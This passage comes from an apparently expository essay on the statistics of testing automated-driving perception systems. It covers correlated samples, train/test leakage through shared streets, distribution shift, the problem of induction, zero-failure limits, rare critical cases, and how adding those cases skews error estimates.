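Groups in real recordings differ in size, because a car may wait at one crossing for a minute and pass the next in a second. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* treats the average group size as a reasonable substitute for m. But Noonan shows that with positive correlation, using the average overstates how informative the data are. The right figure is Σm²/Σm, which gives large groups more weight because they contain more pairs. If 250 groups have 2 pedestrians each and 250 have 38, the average is still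 20, but Σm²/Σm is 36.2 and the effective size drops from 2,083 to 1,244.

The relevant correlation is between errors, and similarity between images is only a rough guide to it. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) compares two reasons why a detector might get a car's position wrong several times in a row. It treats errors caused by rain or snow as independent given the weather, whereas an error caused by the reflective surface of an oncoming car will recur for as long as that car is in view.

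The effective sample size also depends on what the test measures. In an experiment with clustered documents, Noonan found that the same 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent rows for estimating the median of a score and about 621 for estimating its 95th percentile. A driving test set can likewise have different effective sizes for measuring missed pedestrians and false detections of pedestrians.

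Patel and Jung show how much the choice of unit can matter. They tested whether a car detector that uses laser scans still kept its false detections below a chosen limit when conditions changed, for example from clear weather to rain. When they treated every frame as independent, 168 of 240 comparisons gave a definite yes or no, but only 5 did when they counted each recorded sequence once.

Showing that an error rate is below 1% with 95% confidence takes at least 299 independent items with no errors, because 0.99 to the power of 299 is just under 0.05. The nuScenes validation set has 6,019 frames, but they come from only 150 drives. Even 150 may overstate the number of independent items, since some drives are pieces of one longer recording, with the same car, day and weather.

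### Training and test drives on the same streets

Dependence between the training and test data is a form of leakage, in which information about the test data reaches the model. If engineers assign frames to the two sets at random, images taken half a second apart will end up in different sets. Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, interviewed ten engineers at a car maker and found that most knew of the problem. Machine-learning engineers described it as a fault in how people split data, while design and verification engineers thought of it in terms of which situations the data covered. The engineers noticed leakage more often because a result looked odd than because a tool had found it.

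*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a tool that computes a short fingerprint of each image and looks for similar fingerprints across the training and test sets. The paper also cites advice to separate the sets by place and time. Many data sets keep each drive within one set so that neighbouring frames aren't split between training and test, but different drives may still cover the same streets.

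In *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2023) measured how often test samples lie close to training samples in data sets used for online mapping, in which a network draws the lanes and road edges around the car from current sensor readings, without a stored map. The nuScenes cars covered only about 5 square kilometres, and 85.5% of the test samples were within 5 metres of a training sample. In Argoverse 2, which covers 17 square kilometres in six US cities, the figure was 41.9%. They then split both data sets again, using separate districts for training and testing with a similar mix of neighbourhoods in each part, and this cut the overlap to about 1% or less.

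They then trained and tested existing systems on the new division. The score of MapTRv2, the best camera-based system they tested on nuScenes, fell from 72.7 to 26.2 out of 100 on that dataset and from 65.3 to 55.2 on Argoverse 2. They also found that a related system, trained on the original division, had drawn a road edge completely hidden in the camera images. The system used only the current images, so it had probably matched them to a place in its training data and reproduced the road edge from there.

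Training MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives improved its score by up to 24.9 points on the original division but by at most 0.7 on the new one. The extra frames helped the model memorize the streets in those drives but barely improved its performance on other streets, so they added little to the effective sample size.

Memorising streets can obviously help a model with online mapping, since the correct map of a street hardly changes. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) studied end-to-end driving, in which one model plans the vehicle's path directly from sensor data. In NAVSIMv1, the standard benchmark, 89.6% of test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They made a new split with 0.2% overlap and trained each model once on the original training set and once on the new one.

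If each version were tested only on its own test set, the difference in scores would reflect the difficulty of the test sets as well as memory of places, a weakness of the earlier mapping comparison. Poh and colleagues therefore also tested both versions on the same 7,941 scenes, which neither had seen in training. On a 100-point scale for safe and steady progress, the three models with cameras or other sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower when trained on the new division. A baseline without sensors, which can't recognise a place, scored 1.5 points lower.

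The loss was concentrated where the original training drives had been. The model DiffusionDrive lost 6.9 points at places where a training drive had passed within 5 metres in the same direction, but only 0.7 points elsewhere. The share of all scenes on which it scored zero rose from 5.4% to 10.6%.

On nuScenes, the average collision rate of another model, SparseDrive, rose from 0.08% to 0.79% under a geographic split. This is weaker evidence than the NAVSIMv1 results because the test scenes changed along with the training scenes, so some of the tenfold increase could come from streets that are harder to drive.

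By contrast, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) had concluded in August, in *Driving on Memory*, that memorised locations were unlikely to be the main reason for the performance of DrivoR, one of the models in the later study. When they removed Pittsburgh from DrivoR's training data and tested it there on NAVSIMv2, the benchmark's successor, its score rose from 39.0 to 42.7. In a similar experiment with simulated towns, the score hardly changed.

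Poh and colleagues reply that the second stage of NAVSIMv2 uses rendered views away from the recorded path. They repeated the Pittsburgh experiment on recorded scenes with DiffusionDrive and another model, and both lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh but less than one point in the other cities. They didn't repeat it with DrivoR, although DrivoR lost 3.4 points in their main comparison. Their argument is the stronger one for recorded scenes, because the loss appears on identical scenes and mainly where a training drive had passed. It is still unclear whether memory also helps with rendered views.

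In another experiment, Löwens and colleagues showed how useful earlier drives can be by replacing DrivoR's camera input with stored data from training drives within 20 metres. DrivoR couldn't see any current traffic, yet it scored 91.1 on NAVSIMv1, compared with 93.7 with cameras and 72.9 with neither cameras nor stored data. The experiment was possible only because the training drives covered the test streets.

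A guarantee can still hold when the training and test sets share streets. A robotaxi that stays in one district will keep driving on streets from its training data, so a test on those streets can be a fair sample of its future driving. The same test is too easy for a car whose buyers live in other towns. Frames from the training drives themselves are never a fair sample, even for the robotaxi, because it will pass the same junctions again but won't encounter exactly the same scenes.

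### One test set, many models

Information can also leak through test scores. With 10,000 test items, the union bound widens the margin from 1.2 percentage points for one model to 2.2 for the best of a thousand. This assumes that a team could have listed all thousand models before the first test. In practice, a team looks at a score, changes the model and tests again. Abrecht and colleagues note that this also happens in machine-learning competitions, where the organisers withhold the test set but entrants learn about it from repeated evaluations.

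The union bound still works if we count every model the team might have built. Suppose the team's decisions depend on the test data only through the scores. A test on 10,000 items has 10,001 possible scores, so there are up to 10,001 possible second models and about 100 million third ones. After a hundred rounds, ln M is about 912 and the margin is 21 percentage points. If the team learns only whether each model beat the previous best, the number of possible models doubles each round, so after a hundred rounds ln M is 69 and the margin is 6 points. Blum and Hardt (2015) used this principle to design a competition leaderboard that publishes a new score only when it clearly beats the old record.

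These are worst cases, and real teams seem to do much less damage by reusing a test set. Recht and colleagues (2019) collected new test pictures for ImageNet after researchers had competed on the old ones for years. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but models that did better on the old pictures also did better on the new ones, by an even larger margin. If researchers had fitted their models to the old test set, later improvements should have shrunk on the new pictures. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to slightly harder pictures. Abrecht and colleagues similarly report that reuse need not lead a team to choose the wrong model, although the measured performance may be unreliable.

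Using a fresh test set for every model avoids the problem but takes more data. For two perception subsystems in one vehicle, Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that testing each on its own data at 95% overall confidence takes 2.46 times as many frames as a single test. Using two test sets doubles the number of frames, and splitting the allowed 5% chance of a wrong conclusion between the two tests multiplies it by another 1.23.

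### Other times, places and sensors

Driving data are recorded before the vehicle goes into service, and the distribution changes in the meantime. Abrecht and colleagues list seasons, ageing sensors, fashion and new technology as causes, which act on different time scales. They treat mismatches in how people collect and process data as a separate problem. Test images may come from another region, another type of camera or a simulator, and engineers may have adjusted the colours differently.

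Performance drops more when a model is tested in new cities than in new districts of the cities it was trained in. When Lilja and colleagues trained MapTRv2 in some cities and tested it in others, its average score was 21.4 on nuScenes and 45.5 on Argoverse 2, compared with 26.2 and 55.2 in new districts of the training cities.

Patel and Jung's detectors reject any detection whose uncertainty is above a threshold. A threshold chosen on nuScenes let through 8% of the wrong detections on that data set. The same threshold let through about 25% on KITTI, a German data set recorded with different sensors, even though the uncertainty measure was better at separating right from wrong detections on KITTI. Each data set had a separately trained detector, so we can't attribute the difference to the sensors alone. But the example shows that a threshold chosen on one data set can fail on another that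 is in some respects easier.

A recording campaign can also cover the right conditions in the wrong proportions, for example if the test drivers only work office hours. Fernández Llorca and colleagues add that a small difference between training and use often makes a system perform badly, and that a system may fail to recognise familiar objects in new lighting or against new backgrounds. As a remedy, they discuss learning causes instead of associations. This requires data from several distributions and experiments that deliberately change the conditions, so it is still far from a way to certify an existing detector.

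### A bound that holds for any shift

There is a bound that allows for a difference between the two distributions. Call the test distribution Q and the operational distribution P. Their total variation distance, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of cases. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no cases in common. For any loss between 0 and 1,

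R(h, P) ≤ R(h, Q) + TV(P, Q)

To turn Q into P, we have to move an amount of probability equal to TV(P, Q) from some cases to others. In the worst case, it all moves from cases that h gets right to cases that h gets wrong, so the risk rises by TV(P, Q).

Real shifts are rarely like this. Suppose the detector misses 0.8% of pedestrians by day and 2.8% at night. In the test distribution, 10% of pedestrians appear at night, so the risk is 1.0%. In use, 30% appear at night, and the risk is 1.4%. If nothing else changes, the total variation distance is 0.2 and the bound on the risk in use is 21%. The distance doesn't depend on the detector, so the bound must also hold for one that detects every pedestrian by day and none at night.

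The bound is usually vacuous at the level of pixels. If a software update rounded every pixel value to an even number, nobody would notice and the detector's output would hardly change. But almost no image from before the update consists entirely of even values, so the distance would be practically 1. We also can't estimate the distance from recordings, because two sets of camera images normally have no image in common whether or not their distributions differ.

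A small distance between the test and use distributions would not establish that the system is safe. If children who run into the road make up 1 in 100,000 pedestrians in the test set and 5 in 100,000 in use, this difference adds only 0.00004 to the distance, but the dangerous situation is five times as common in use.

Ben-David and colleagues (2010) replaced total variation with a distance that compares the two distributions only on sets where two models of a given class disagree. Developers can estimate this distance without labels, and a change in rounding need not affect it much. However, their bound also includes the lowest combined error that a single model in the class can achieve on the two distributions. Developers need labelled data from the operational distribution to measure that error, and with enough such data they could run an ordinary test.

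### What could justify the assumption

Random sampling can make the i.i.d. assumption true by design. Suppose a fleet records all its driving for a year, a computer picks moments independently and at random from the whole archive, and annotators label them. The labelled moments are i.i.d. draws from that year's driving, whatever the traffic was like, because the randomness comes from the computer. High dimensionality doesn't prevent such random draws, although Abrecht and colleagues say that even an approximately i.i.d. sample is very hard to get for such high-dimensional data, especially in the tails. The practical obstacle is that the fleet must already be driving and recording wherever and whenever the system will work.

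A large data set is no substitute for random selection. Meng (2018) derived an exact formula for the error of an average over n recorded items from a population of N:

error = r · √((N − n)/n) · σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the loss in the population, and r is the correlation between an item's loss and whether it was recorded. Suppose recording cars meet 1% of a city's pedestrians, mostly by day, so r is −0.005. If the true miss rate is 1%, σ is about 0.1, and the measured rate is about half a percentage point too low. The error is the same whether the recorded 1% is ten thousand people or ten million. A random sample of about 400 would typically be just as accurate.

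Developers can also look for a shift by comparing new recordings with the test set. This works for common conditions, such as more rain than expected, but has little power to detect shifts in rare ones. In the example of the children who run into the road, the rate is 1 in 100,000 pedestrians in the test distribution and 5 in 100,000 in use. With 10,000 pedestrians from each source, there is a 55% chance that neither set includes such a child and an 88% chance that they include at most one between them, which is too few for any statistical test to reveal much. Telling the two rates apart with reasonable reliability would take around 200,000 pedestrians from each source.

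A check can also measure the wrong thing. In one of Patel and Jung's comparisons, the average share of false detections per frame rose from 9% in clear weather to 17% in rain. But a standard measure of how well the detector's uncertainty separates right from wrong detections improved slightly, from 0.844 to 0.856. A check that used only this measure would have missed the rise in false detections.

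All of these methods deal with past driving, and nobody can sample driving that hasn't happened yet. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that any inference from past to future assumes the future will resemble the past. Logic can't prove this assumption, because nature could change without contradiction, and experience can't prove it either, because any argument from experience already relies on it. The assumption that test data and operational data share a distribution is a statistical version of the same principle.

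Harman and Kulkarni (2007), in *Reliable Reasoning*, treat the problem of induction as a question about which methods of inference are reliable, and they turn to statistical learning theory for an answer. Its bounds hold for any distribution, but the theorems assume that the distribution stays the same, so they can't give a reason to expect next year's traffic to have last year's distribution.

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, seem to support an even more radical scepticism. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) explain them with an example in which someone predicts each morning for three days whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the previous days. There are 8 possible sequences of good and bad days and 128 possible prediction rules. Every rule makes no mistakes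 in one sequence, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. Averaged over the 8 sequences, every rule is therefore wrong half the time, so a rule that expects tomorrow to be like today does no better than one that expects the opposite.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to the averaging, which gives every sequence the same weight. If all 8 sequences are equally probable, each day is an independent coin toss, and past days provide no information about future ones. Weighting the sequences equally therefore amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, and they see no reason to accept that assumption. They do accept that no rule that uses only data can succeed in every situation, so each rule must favour some situations over others.

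They argue that this doesn't leave all methods equally unjustified. Besides the data, many standard methods need a class of models that the user considers suitable. The theory can show that such a method does nearly as well as the best model in the class. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, describes this justification as relative to the chosen class and says there is no absolute justification for any class.

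These theorems are a bigger problem for training methods than for test scores. If the right answers were coin tosses, a pedestrian detector would be wrong on about half its test items, and the test-set bound on its risk would be correctly high. An error rate of 1% on 10,000 randomly drawn items is overwhelming evidence that the answers are not coin tosses. Hume's problem remains, because the result is evidence only about the distribution those items were drawn from.

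One response to Hume is to stop looking for a single principle that justifies all induction. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that both Hume's argument and the no-free-lunch debate presuppose that we need one. Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, argues that particular facts about a subject justify inferences about it. For a robotaxi, the relevant facts might be that the company has ordered the same cameras, that the city plans no new tram line and that people's bodies will be about the same size next year. These facts are good reasons to expect some features of the distribution to last, but not others, such as which vehicles people will ride. Critics answer that we know these facts by induction too, so that induction also needs justifying. This is a fair objection to Norton's view as an answer to Hume. The view is still an improvement for engineers, because they can check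 facts such as which cameras the company has ordered.

Even in a perfectly stable world, we would still have to choose which distribution to use. John Venn noticed in the nineteenth century that any case belongs to many classes, each with its own frequency, and philosophers call the choice among them the reference class problem. For example, a child crossing a street on a rainy night is a pedestrian, a pedestrian at night, a pedestrian at night in the rain and a child. Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics.

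The advice soon runs out of data. Suppose the detector's test results, counted at four levels of detail, are as follows:

| Class | Pedestrians in the test | Missed | 95% upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 100 | 1.2% |
| At night | 1,000 | 28 | 3.8% |
| At night in the rain | 100 | 4 | 8.9% |
| Children at night in the rain | 2 | 0 | 78% |

All four limits are correct if the pedestrians are i.i.d. and someone chose the classes before seeing the results. Limits for narrower classes are more relevant to the child in the street but less informative.

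Hájek (2007), in *The Reference Class Problem is Your Problem Too*, argues that the difficulty affects every major interpretation of probability, including those that don't define it as a frequency. He takes conditional probabilities as basic, so a miss rate always depends on the conditions chosen, and no single rate is the true one. Which conditions to use depends on the decision. An authority approving a whole fleet can reasonably use the rate over all the pedestrians the fleet will meet. A company deciding whether to send its cars out on a rainy night needs the rate for rainy nights, but this test included only 100 pedestrians in those conditions.

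## Why random samples contain too few critical cases

Most situations that worry safety engineers are rarer than rainy nights. A random sample often contains no critical cases of a given kind, and enlarging the sample adds them so slowly that engineers include them on purpose.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose one pedestrian in 10,000 is a child who runs out between parked vans. A random test set of 10,000 pedestrians contains one such child on average, but the probability that it contains none is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 37%. A team that wants a 95% chance of at least one needs about 30,000 pedestrians. Even if the set contains three such children and the detector finds all of them, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate for these children is still 63%. Getting the limit below 1% takes 299 error-free items, as noted earlier, and a random sample needs about 3 million pedestrians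 to contain that many of these children.

These limits come from a simple case of the exact binomial limit. If each of n independent trials fails with probability p, the probability that none fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this equals 0.05:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = −ln 20. The logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so

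p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a system has no failures in n independent random trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. For a detector that misses none of 10,000 randomly sampled pedestrians, the limit is 0.03%. For 99.99% confidence, the 3 becomes 9.2. At either confidence level, reducing the limit tenfold takes ten times as many trials. These are the lowest limits possible for a given number of trials, because they assume no failures. A single failure raises the 3 to about 4.7 at 95% confidence.

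There are also many kinds of rare situation. If there are a thousand, each involving one pedestrian in 100,000, together they involve 1% of all pedestrians. A random test set of 10,000 pedestrians will contain about a hundred of these, but about 905 of the thousand kinds won't appear in it. Doubling the test set still leaves out about 819.

The limit on the overall miss rate is still valid, but it barely constrains the miss rate for any one kind of case. A detector that misses every child who runs out between vans has a risk only 0.01 percentage points higher than one that finds them all.

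### Miles and labelled images

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the zero-failure rule to whole vehicles. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A fleet of automated vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred vehicles driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

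A real fleet will probably have some deaths, which makes the required distances much longer. The number of deaths varies by roughly its square root, so estimating the rate to within 20% takes about (1.96/0.2)², or 96, deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles. A fleet that is 20% safer than human drivers needs 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating that it is safer at all, and one that is only 5% safer needs 215 billion. Injuries are about seventy times as frequent as deaths, so the test that takes 11 billion miles with deaths takes 161 million with injuries. Fleets in commercial service now cover such distances, but Kalra and Paddock wanted to know what developers could show before release.

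Kalra and Paddock's calculation treats the vehicle as a complete unknown. In a December 2025 mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher who had worked on a follow-up study objects that nobody develops a vehicle without precautions that already justify some confidence. The researcher argues that it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds. Suppose engineers think that the vehicle either practically never kills anyone or has exactly the human fatality rate. If they start out 90% confident that it practically never kills anyone, 69 million miles without a death will raise their confidence to 95%. If they start at 50%, they need 270 million miles without a death to reach 95%, almost as many as Kalra and Paddock calculated. Prior confidence can therefore greatly reduce the driving needed, but it needs evidence of its own, and the researcher concedes that strong claims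 remain hard to prove.

Testing perception also requires someone to label the images. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* estimates how many labelled images a direct test of perception would need in Germany, where traffic killed 3,046 people in 2019. The estimate starts with the distance driven per death and adjusts it in four steps.

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
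| Distance per death | 250 million km | 2.5 billion km | Official statistics; the high figure adds an assumed factor of 10 |
| Spacing of labelled images | Every 10 m: 25 billion images | Every metre: 2.5 trillion | Assumption |
| Zero-failure rule | × 3: 75 billion | × 9.2: 23 trillion | Calculation, for 95% and 99.99% confidence |
| Safety compared with human drivers | × 10: 750 billion | × 100: 2,300 trillion | Assumption |
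| Perception's share of the permitted risk | One half: 1.5 trillion | One tenth: 23,000 trillion | Assumption |

The first factor of 10 is included because many of the deaths weren't a driver's fault and some accidents kill more than one person. Both make the distance per fatal accident caused by a driver longer than 250 million km. The wider spacing depends on the earlier assumption that images ten metres apart are almost uncorrelated. If errors cluster over longer stretches, gathering the same evidence requires more driving.

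Gottschalk and colleagues give no deeper justification for demanding that machines be 10 to 100 times as safe as people, and call for research and public debate on the number. They point out that even a hundredfold improvement would leave about 30 deaths a year in Germany, compared with about 4 from lightning. Perception is allotted only part of the permitted risk because other parts of a vehicle can also cause fatal accidents.

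The high estimate is about 15,000 times the low one. A factor of 5,000 comes from the assumptions and only a factor of 3 from the choice of confidence level, so neither figure is a measurement. But the number of images remains very large even if we require only human-level safety and allocate all of the permitted risk to perception, which reduces the low estimate from 1.5 trillion images to 75 billion. At five minutes per image, labelling 75 billion images would take 3 million people one year. Automatic labelling could reduce this work but not the amount of driving. The original low estimate of 1.5 trillion images implies 15 billion km, about 2% of all the driving in Germany in 2019, and the high estimate implies thirty years of all German driving.

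Labelling the images by hand would cost 1.2 trillion euros in the low case and 518,000 trillion in the high case (the paper's text gives 51,800 trillion, but its table gives ten times as much). Germany's GDP in 2019 was 3.5 trillion euros. Counting injuries instead of deaths would cut the number of images needed by a factor of about a hundred.

Gottschalk and colleagues don't skip images with no other road users in them, although doing so would reduce the work, because some fatal accidents with driver-assistance systems began in situations that people would have considered harmless. A direct measurement of safety shouldn't assume that we can tell dangerous images from harmless ones. Building a test set of critical cases requires that assumption to some degree.

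### The curse of rarity

More data helps little if nearly all of it is irrelevant. In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) call this problem the curse of rarity. The events of interest are so improbable that most data contains almost no information about them. Liu and Feng distinguish this from the better-known curse of dimensionality, in which inputs made of many numbers have so many possible values that any data set covers them thinly.

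The effect on measurement is easy to calculate. If we estimate a failure probability p from n random trials, the standard error as a fraction of p is

√((1 − p) / np)

When p is one in a million, a million trials give a standard error as large as p. Reducing the error to a tenth of p takes a hundred million trials.

Liu and Feng are mainly concerned with training. A training algorithm repeatedly estimates a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the network's parameters, by averaging the contributions of a sample of training items. Call one item's contribution X, and let ρ be the share of critical items. If ordinary items contribute zero on average, replacing each of their contributions by zero leaves the expected gradient unchanged and removes their noise. Liu and Feng further assume that X² has the same average for critical items as for all items. They then prove that

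variance with critical items only ≤ ρ · variance with all items

If one item in a million is critical, the usual estimate is at least a million times as variable and needs a million times as many items to be as precise.

The two assumptions are hard to satisfy together. At the start of training, a network with random parameters does about equally badly on everything, so X² may well have the same average for ordinary and critical items, but ordinary items still contribute a lot. Late in training, ordinary items contribute little on average, but the errors, and so the large values of X, are concentrated in the critical items. The factor of a million is therefore an extreme case. The theorem also doesn't reduce the amount of driving, because the better estimate leaves out ordinary items only after someone has collected them. Someone still has to search for critical items or find a way to produce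 them.

Liu and Feng recommend training on near misses as well as crashes, because a network that has to learn to avoid crashes needs examples of both success and failure. They add that research on imbalanced image data usually deals with ratios of around 100 to 1, whereas ordinary driving can outnumber critical events by a million to 1.

### Tests that look for faults

*Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) distinguishes debug testing, which looks for faults, from operational testing, which is acceptance testing with inputs drawn at random from the operational distribution. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to automated vehicles. Accumulating miles in ordinary traffic is operational testing, while running selected scenarios is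 closer to debug testing.

Operational testing also finds faults, and it tends to find the most frequent ones first. The Cleanroom development method dropped debug testing almost entirely, which dismayed people who wrote flight-control software. To find out who was right, Frankl and colleagues compared operational and debug testing by the failure probability that remains after developers fix every fault the tests reveal.

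Their model uses failure regions. A failure region is a set of inputs on which the software fails and which a single fix removes. Suppose there is only one, and an input in operation falls into it with probability q. All of t random tests miss it with probability (1 − q)ᵗ. In that case the failure probability stays at q, and otherwise it drops to zero. If a directed test hits the region with probability d, the expected failure probabilities after testing and fixing are

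random tests: q(1 − q)ᵗ

directed tests: q(1 − d)ᵗ

If directed and random tests cost the same, directed tests are better whenever d is greater than q. If directed tests cost more, the budget allows fewer of them. When the probabilities are small, we can then compare the two kinds by multiplying d and q each by the number of tests of that kind the budget allows.

Testers don't know d, because they don't know where the faults are. In the version that Zhao and colleagues adopt, testers divide the inputs into n scenarios and run the same number of random tests in each. For example, with 10,000 tests and 100 scenarios, they run 100 tests per scenario.

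Directed testing works better if the fault is in a rare scenario. Suppose children who run out between vans are one pedestrian in 10,000, and the detector misses a tenth of them, so q is 10 misses per million pedestrians. Random testing has only a 10% chance of revealing the fault and leaves an expected 9 misses per million. Directed testing includes 100 such children, so it will almost certainly reveal the fault, and it leaves an expected rate of less than 0.0003 misses per million.

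Random testing works better than directed testing when the fault is in a common scenario. Suppose half of all pedestrians use a crossing by day, and the detector misses one in a thousand of them because of an unusual item of clothing. Then q is 500 in a million. Random testing includes about 5,000 of these pedestrians and leaves an expected 3.4 misses per million. Directed testing includes only 100 and probably doesn't find the fault, so it leaves an expected 452 misses per million.

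When faults are hard to hit, directed testing does better than random testing if the faulty scenario makes up less than 1/n of operation, which in this example is one pedestrian in a hundred. Critical cases are usually far rarer than that, so the model strongly supports directed tests for them. The model also shows what a team loses if it spends its whole budget on such tests.

When a program has several faults, the better testing method can depend on how many tests are run. In an example from Frankl and colleagues, a program has one large fault that causes a failure in one run out of 1,000, and 19 small faults that each cause a failure in one run out of 10,000. Directed tests are good at finding the large fault but almost never find the small ones. After 400 tests, the expected failure probability is 0.00226 with directed testing and 0.00250 with random testing, although random testing is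 more likely to have found at least one fault. The two methods are equal at about 1,318 tests. After 10,000, random testing has reduced the expected failure probability to 0.0007, while directed testing leaves it at 0.0019 because it has found almost none of the small faults.

Frankl and colleagues also describe a "debugger's nightmare", in which directed tests keep finding faults that hardly ever cause a failure in use. Zhao and colleagues have the same worry about driving scenarios. They cite the IBM study's finding that some faults appear only once in 5,000 years. They say these faults make up over 60% of the total, rather than the third given earlier, probably because their figure includes the next-rarest group.

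For a car, however, a 5,000-year fault can matter. Kalra and Paddock put the death rate for human driving at one per 92 million miles, which is one death in about 420 years of continuous driving at 25 miles per hour. Twelve 5,000-year faults that killed someone each time they appeared would together match that rate. Frankl and colleagues rank faults only by how often they cause failures, but they note that the model can be applied separately to failures of a given severity. If we count only fatal failures, some very rare faults become worth searching for.

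Both papers assume that a fix removes a failure region and creates no new one. This is optimistic even for ordinary software, and more so for a neural network. Developers usually fix a network by training it further on examples like the ones it got wrong, which changes parameters it also uses for other inputs. A detector trained this way to find children between vans may start missing people it used to find.

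Frankl and colleagues conclude that only debug testing offers some hope of further improving very reliable systems, since random tests hardly ever reveal a failure in them. But they add that debug testing can't demonstrate the reliability it may have achieved, which would take an infeasible amount of operational testing.

### Finding and making critical cases

A search for critical cases needs some idea of how harm comes about. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) reviews 86 papers on such searches and describes the chain of events that leads to harm. A triggering condition, such as glare, makes a component fail. For example, a camera-based detector misses the car in front. If the failure lasts for one image, the software that tracks objects over time will probably make up for it. If it lasts longer, the vehicle may not brake, which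 does harm only if the car in front is close. Zhang and colleagues note that harm generally requires both a triggering condition and a dangerous traffic situation. Some searches look for one or the other, and some look for combinations of the two.

Recorded driving is the most direct source of critical cases. Waymo's 2025 long-tail data set, described earlier, came from a search that kept 0.03% of the miles in its logs. All 4,021 of its segments are of this rare kind, whereas a random selection of the same size from the same logs would have contained about one. Its 1,505 test segments are still too few to give tight limits for each kind of situation. If a team divided them evenly among ten kinds, the best possible 95% limit for each would be about 2%, and it would apply only to situations like those in the collection. The 2026 collection of 1,000 difficult or unusual scenes has 400 for testing,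 or 40 for each of ten kinds, which gives a limit of about 7%.

A search of recordings also finds only the situations that its filters and reviewers flag as unusual. A situation that looks ordinary to people but causes a network to make errors will stay in the discarded 99.97%.

Engineers can instead work from a list of what might go wrong. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, mention a method that combines properties of a scene with words such as "more". For example, combining "more" with the brightness of a light source suggests overexposed objects, and engineers can then look for or stage images of them. They can also label each image with conditions such as weather and road type and check which combinations are missing.

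Sahu and Carlan combine several such checks in a four-step procedure. They choose a measure of data quality and the type of fault it can reveal, add test data where the measure is too low, and run the model on the new data. If the model's performance drops, the new data has exposed a weakness and is worth keeping. They then repeat the procedure with another measure.

They tried this on a network that recognises stop signs. It missed 3.33% of the signs in the original images and 32.6% after they added artificial snow. A second network marks railway track in images. Its score for overlap with the correct area was 57.68% without artificial fog and 43.87% with it. Its test set covered 712 of the 714 possible pairs of conditions, but fog wasn't on the list of conditions, so the 99.7% coverage did not reflect this weakness.

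Coverage is weak evidence even for conditions on the list, because one image is enough to count a combination as covered. One success in one trial gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 95% on the failure rate, by the exact version of the zero-failure rule.

The results with snow and fog show that these networks are sensitive to a particular way of altering the image. They don't establish how well the networks would do in real snow, which also covers signs, changes the light and wets the lens. Sahu and Carlan made synthetic images because they lacked the resources to collect real ones, and they leave open whether such images are an adequate substitute. They would expect teams on a full project to collect data on a test track or on the road.

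The same question applies to whole simulated scenarios. Zhao and colleagues propose checking a simulator by comparing its failure rate with the rate on the road. In their made-up example, a vehicle has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They want at least 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by less than 2 percentage points, but the calculation gives only 83%, so the simulator fails the check.

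This works for near misses that happen in 3% of scenarios. But if a failure happens once in a million scenarios, 500 road scenarios will almost certainly contain none, and a simulator that never produces the failure will match the road results perfectly. Zhao and colleagues recognise this problem, so they also want evidence that the simulator's physical models are right and that its developers built it carefully.

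## What added critical cases do to the performance estimate

Once engineers have found or staged enough critical cases, they often add them to an ordinary test set and report one error rate for the whole set. This rate depends on how many critical cases they added as well as on the detector. It can be several times the detector's error rate in use, and ranking two detectors by it can put the worse one first.

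### The mixture formula

Divide everything the system will meet into strata, so that each input belongs to exactly one. Let wₖ be the share of stratum k in operation, and let rₖ be the model's error rate on inputs from that stratum as they occur in operation. The risk in use is then

R = Σ wₖ · rₖ, summed over all strata k

Zhao and colleagues write the probability that an automated vehicle fails in a random scenario as this sum, with one term for each type of scenario. The formula follows from the law of total probability and holds for any division into strata.

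Now suppose stratum k has the share vₖ in a test set, and testers drew the items within each stratum at random. The test error then estimates

T = Σ vₖ · rₖ

The error rates are the same as before, and only the shares have changed. With two strata, ordinary cases (k = 0) and critical cases (k = 1), subtracting one sum from the other gives

T − R = (v₁ − w₁) · (r₁ − r₀)

Adding critical cases distorts the estimated error rate by their excess share (their share of the test set minus their share in deployment) multiplied by the difference between the error rates on critical and ordinary cases. The distortion is zero if the two shares are equal or if the model has the same error rate on both kinds of case.

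Wiesbrock's dogs-and-cats example is a case of this formula. The supplier has promised the customer 90% accuracy, and the classifier's accuracy in Germany is 90.7%. The tester who measured 94% would accept the classifier and the one who measured 86% would reject it, although both labelled every picture correctly. A tester can get any result between 85% and 95% by choosing the mix of dog and cat pictures.

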